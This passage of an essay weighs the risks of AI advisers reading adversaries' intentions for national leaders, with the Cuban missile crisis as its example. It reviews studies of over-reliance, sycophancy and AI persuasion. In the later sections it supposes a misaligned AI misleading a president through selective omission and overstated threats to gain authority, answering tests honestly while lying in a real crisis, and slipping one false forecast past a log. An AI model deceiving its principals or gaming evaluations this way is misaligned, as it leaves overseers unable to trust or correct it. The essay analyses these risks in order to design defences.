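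Models playing fictional leaders may behave differently from a model that has a real leader's file. They also differ from one another. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites tests in which Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old. It also cites a finding that models were most aggressive when playing the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison of models with national security experts, in which the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the scenario's details.

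An error would probably reach the president indirectly. An analyst might ask the virtual leader how he would respond to a proposed trade and include the answer in a draft as one consideration among several. After an editor shortens the draft, the president may read only that analysts expect a refusal. If the CIA, the State Department and the Pentagon all consult the same system, he may find the same mistake in three papers and count it as three independent opinions.

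The analyst is best placed to notice a misleading answer, since he knows the country and sees the answer before anyone edits it. It is hard to say how often he would notice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer.

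In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those totals include many trials where the AI was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following the AI when it was wrong, and the public had an 18.2% chance. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of all trials.

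In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Distrust can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

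Soldiers may therefore ignore good advice from an AI more often than they accept bad advice. The same may not be true of analysts who use a leader model, because the cadets had a guide that showed them the right answer, and no such guide exists for Khrushchev's intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favorable view of AI. An analyst might have to reread hundreds of cables overnight to correct a leader model.

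An AI's good record can make people less likely to catch its mistakes. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of over-reliance with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen the virtual leader answer forty routine questions correctly has little reason to check the next answer closely.

A leader has even less chance of catching an error of omission. If a system never raises the possibility of missiles in Cuba, he has nothing to disagree with. Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors because their participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

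### A reading bent toward the user

A user who reveals what he hopes to hear can unintentionally bias an AI system's assessment. Researchers call an AI's excessive agreement with its user sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. According to Stanford (2026), where some of the researchers work, the models endorsed harmful behavior that users described, such as deceit or lawbreaking, 47% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who discussed a real quarrel with a sycophantic AI came away more convinced that they had been right and more inclined to use it again.

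Personal quarrels are very different from foreign intelligence, but *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) found something similar in data analysis. Allen and Peterson invented a set of hospital prices in which a merger had raised prices by a known amount, and asked 14 models to measure the effect. They ran 2,160 trials, half of them on the same data relabeled as a chain of stores. Some prompts asked neutrally for the effect, while others began "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, often moved their answers furthest toward what the user wanted.

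That prompt is more than a hint, and a model could reasonably have taken it as a request for a brief arguing one side. But officials ask for such briefs too. An official who asks for the case that Khrushchev will settle may have forgotten, by the time he takes it into a meeting, that he asked for only one side.

Suppose Kennedy and several of his advisers had each consulted the same AI system on the afternoon of October 27. Kennedy asks why Khrushchev will insist that the U.S. remove its missiles from Turkey. Thompson asks how Khrushchev could drop that demand. LeMay asks why the Soviets will not retaliate if the Air Force strikes Cuba on Monday. Each gets a fluent answer with quotations from Khrushchev and becomes surer of what he already thought. Their disagreement would be harder to settle, because each would believe that an expert agreed with him.

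Sycophantic AI can mislead even a careful person. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who forms a hypothesis from one piece of evidence and tells it to the AI. The AI supplies more examples that fit. He takes them for a fair sample and, following Bayes' theorem, becomes more confident. But the AI would have found examples for whatever he proposed, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his confidence. *SWAY* (2026) sums up several studies that also found users growing more confident without necessarily getting closer to the truth.

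The user is the person least likely to notice an AI's sycophancy, since the answer pleases him and sounds right. A colleague who asked the AI the opposite question would notice once the two compared answers, but officials who consult a chatbot privately may never compare them. Thompson told the president directly that he disagreed. Plenty of human advisers would not have, so a sycophantic AI may be no worse than many of the people a president already listens to.

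### Deliberate distortion

A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could deliberately mislead a leader, for example by overstating an adversary's readiness to attack. It might do this because an emergency would serve its aims, for instance by giving it wider authority or leaving fewer people to check its work.

An AI could mislead a leader without inventing evidence. In November 1983, it could have reported truthfully that the Soviets were arming fighter-bombers in East Germany, but left out the signs that they were reacting to a NATO exercise. A president who read this might have raised the alert level of his own forces. The Soviets would have seen that and prepared further, so the AI's next report would have been both alarming and accurate, and honest analysts would have agreed with it.

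AI systems can argue well enough to make this worrying. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader. In the first three, participants discussed a question of British policy and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, participants moved 4.7 points toward the persuader's side after talking to ordinary recruits, 8.3 points after talking to elite debaters, including four world champions, and about 13 points after talking to an AI. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by about 7.

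The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message to the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

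Unlike a president's advisers, the participants were strangers to the persuader, had little at stake, and did not know whether they were talking to an AI. Knowing more about the subject helped them resist the AI only a little, since its advantage over humans was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 among the less informed. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later, but the Cuban crisis lasted only thirteen days. Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, which fairly describes Thompson in the ExComm.

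There is much less evidence that current models would use this skill against the person they are advising. The models in Payne's wargame often deceived each other, but they were playing rivals who could gain from deception. The game shows that models can plan a deception, but it is weak evidence that one would deceive a president who had asked for its help.

Someone would have to see the raw reports without going through the AI system to notice that it was misleading a leader. In 1990 Lang could look at the Iraqi troops and discount the reassurances. If an AI system also chooses which photographs and intercepts the analysts see, nobody may be able to do the same. The developers might detect a misaligned system by studying how it works, but they would rarely know enough about the adversary to see that a particular warning was exaggerated.

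### The case for an AI adviser

Thompson had weaknesses that an AI does not share. Kennedy got only a few sentences from him on the most important question, in a crowded room, and apparently never heard that in July Khrushchev had proposed trading missiles for bases. An aide with an AI model of Khrushchev could ask for every time he had mentioned American bases. The aide could also ask what would change the forecast, then remove the second letter from the file and ask again, and the system would not get tired or take offense.

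An agency could also correct the system. If its forecasts of attack ran twenty points too high in test after test, the agency could subtract twenty points or retrain it, which nobody could have done with Thompson. Allen and Peterson similarly argue that developers can in principle design sycophancy out of a model more easily than anyone can train bias out of a person. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) thinks AI could help leaders by challenging their assumptions, but warns that it might also make groupthink worse.

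This argument is strong when the system is honestly mistaken, and fairly strong when it is sycophantic, provided somebody tests for sycophancy. It is much weaker when the system is misaligned. Long questioning would give such a system more chances to persuade, and asking it many times would only produce versions of the same opinion. If it could tell a test from a real crisis, it could answer the tests honestly and still mislead the leader in the crisis.

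### How much the checks would catch

If an agency logs forecasts before the events, nobody can later improve the adviser's record from memory, as Thompson's colleagues improved his. A log is also good at exposing a constant bias. If 200 events each had a 25% chance of happening and the system gave each one 45%, the log would show 90 expected events and about 50 actual ones, a gap far too large to be chance.

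But suppose the system gave 199 honest forecasts and one false one, a 45% chance that the adversary would attack. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. That one false forecast would worsen the system's average score by about 0.0002, which nobody would notice. A log therefore helps protect a president from a bad forecaster but offers little protection from one that lies only at a chosen moment. If an early warning provoked the other side into preparing for war, it might even appear in the log as a success.

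Showing the evidence for each interpretation helps only if somebody can check it quickly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance on an AI, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. In the persuasion experiments, too, a long list of claims moved people whether or not the claims were true. A president would be better off with one page citing three documents that an aide could pull from the file than with thirty pages of argument. He would still need someone to look for what the page left out.

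A rival reading is most useful when it comes from different evidence. A second AI model is a weak rival, because it has probably learned from much the same text and may be just as likely to give answers that please the user. If the two models disagree, the analyst at least learns that the answer depends on which one he asks. A human specialist with his own sources is better, if he writes down his view before he sees the AI's. According to *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide first also reduces over-reliance on AI. A rival reading takes time, which was short on October 27, so an agency would need to have rival specialists at work before a crisis began.

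Keeping prediction apart from recommendation is mainly a defense against sycophancy. Thompson told Kennedy both what Khrushchev would accept and what Kennedy should offer, and Kennedy could not tell how far Thompson's own preference had shaped the prediction. An AI system could instead estimate how the adversary would respond to each of several offers without learning which one the president favored. Someone with no opinion about the offers would have to write the questions, and the system might still guess the president's preference from the files. The separation would do little against deliberate distortion, because a forecast that the adversary will probably strike by morning is effectively a recommendation.

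Unlike the other checks, a fallback limits the damage even if nobody ever finds the mistake. Kennedy did not need to know whether Thompson was right, because he could still have offered a public trade through U Thant. A false warning of attack is dangerous partly because it makes a president think there is no time for a fallback. If he believes that missiles will launch within hours, he will not wait two days to see whether a letter works. He would need to decide before any crisis that no AI system's reading of an adversary could justify a first strike unless people had confirmed it from sources the system did not control.

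Thompson apparently never learned of the U Thant plan, so he could not argue against it or accidentally reveal it. An AI adviser with access to the president's files would know about any such plan, and if it were misaligned, it would know which plan it had to discredit.
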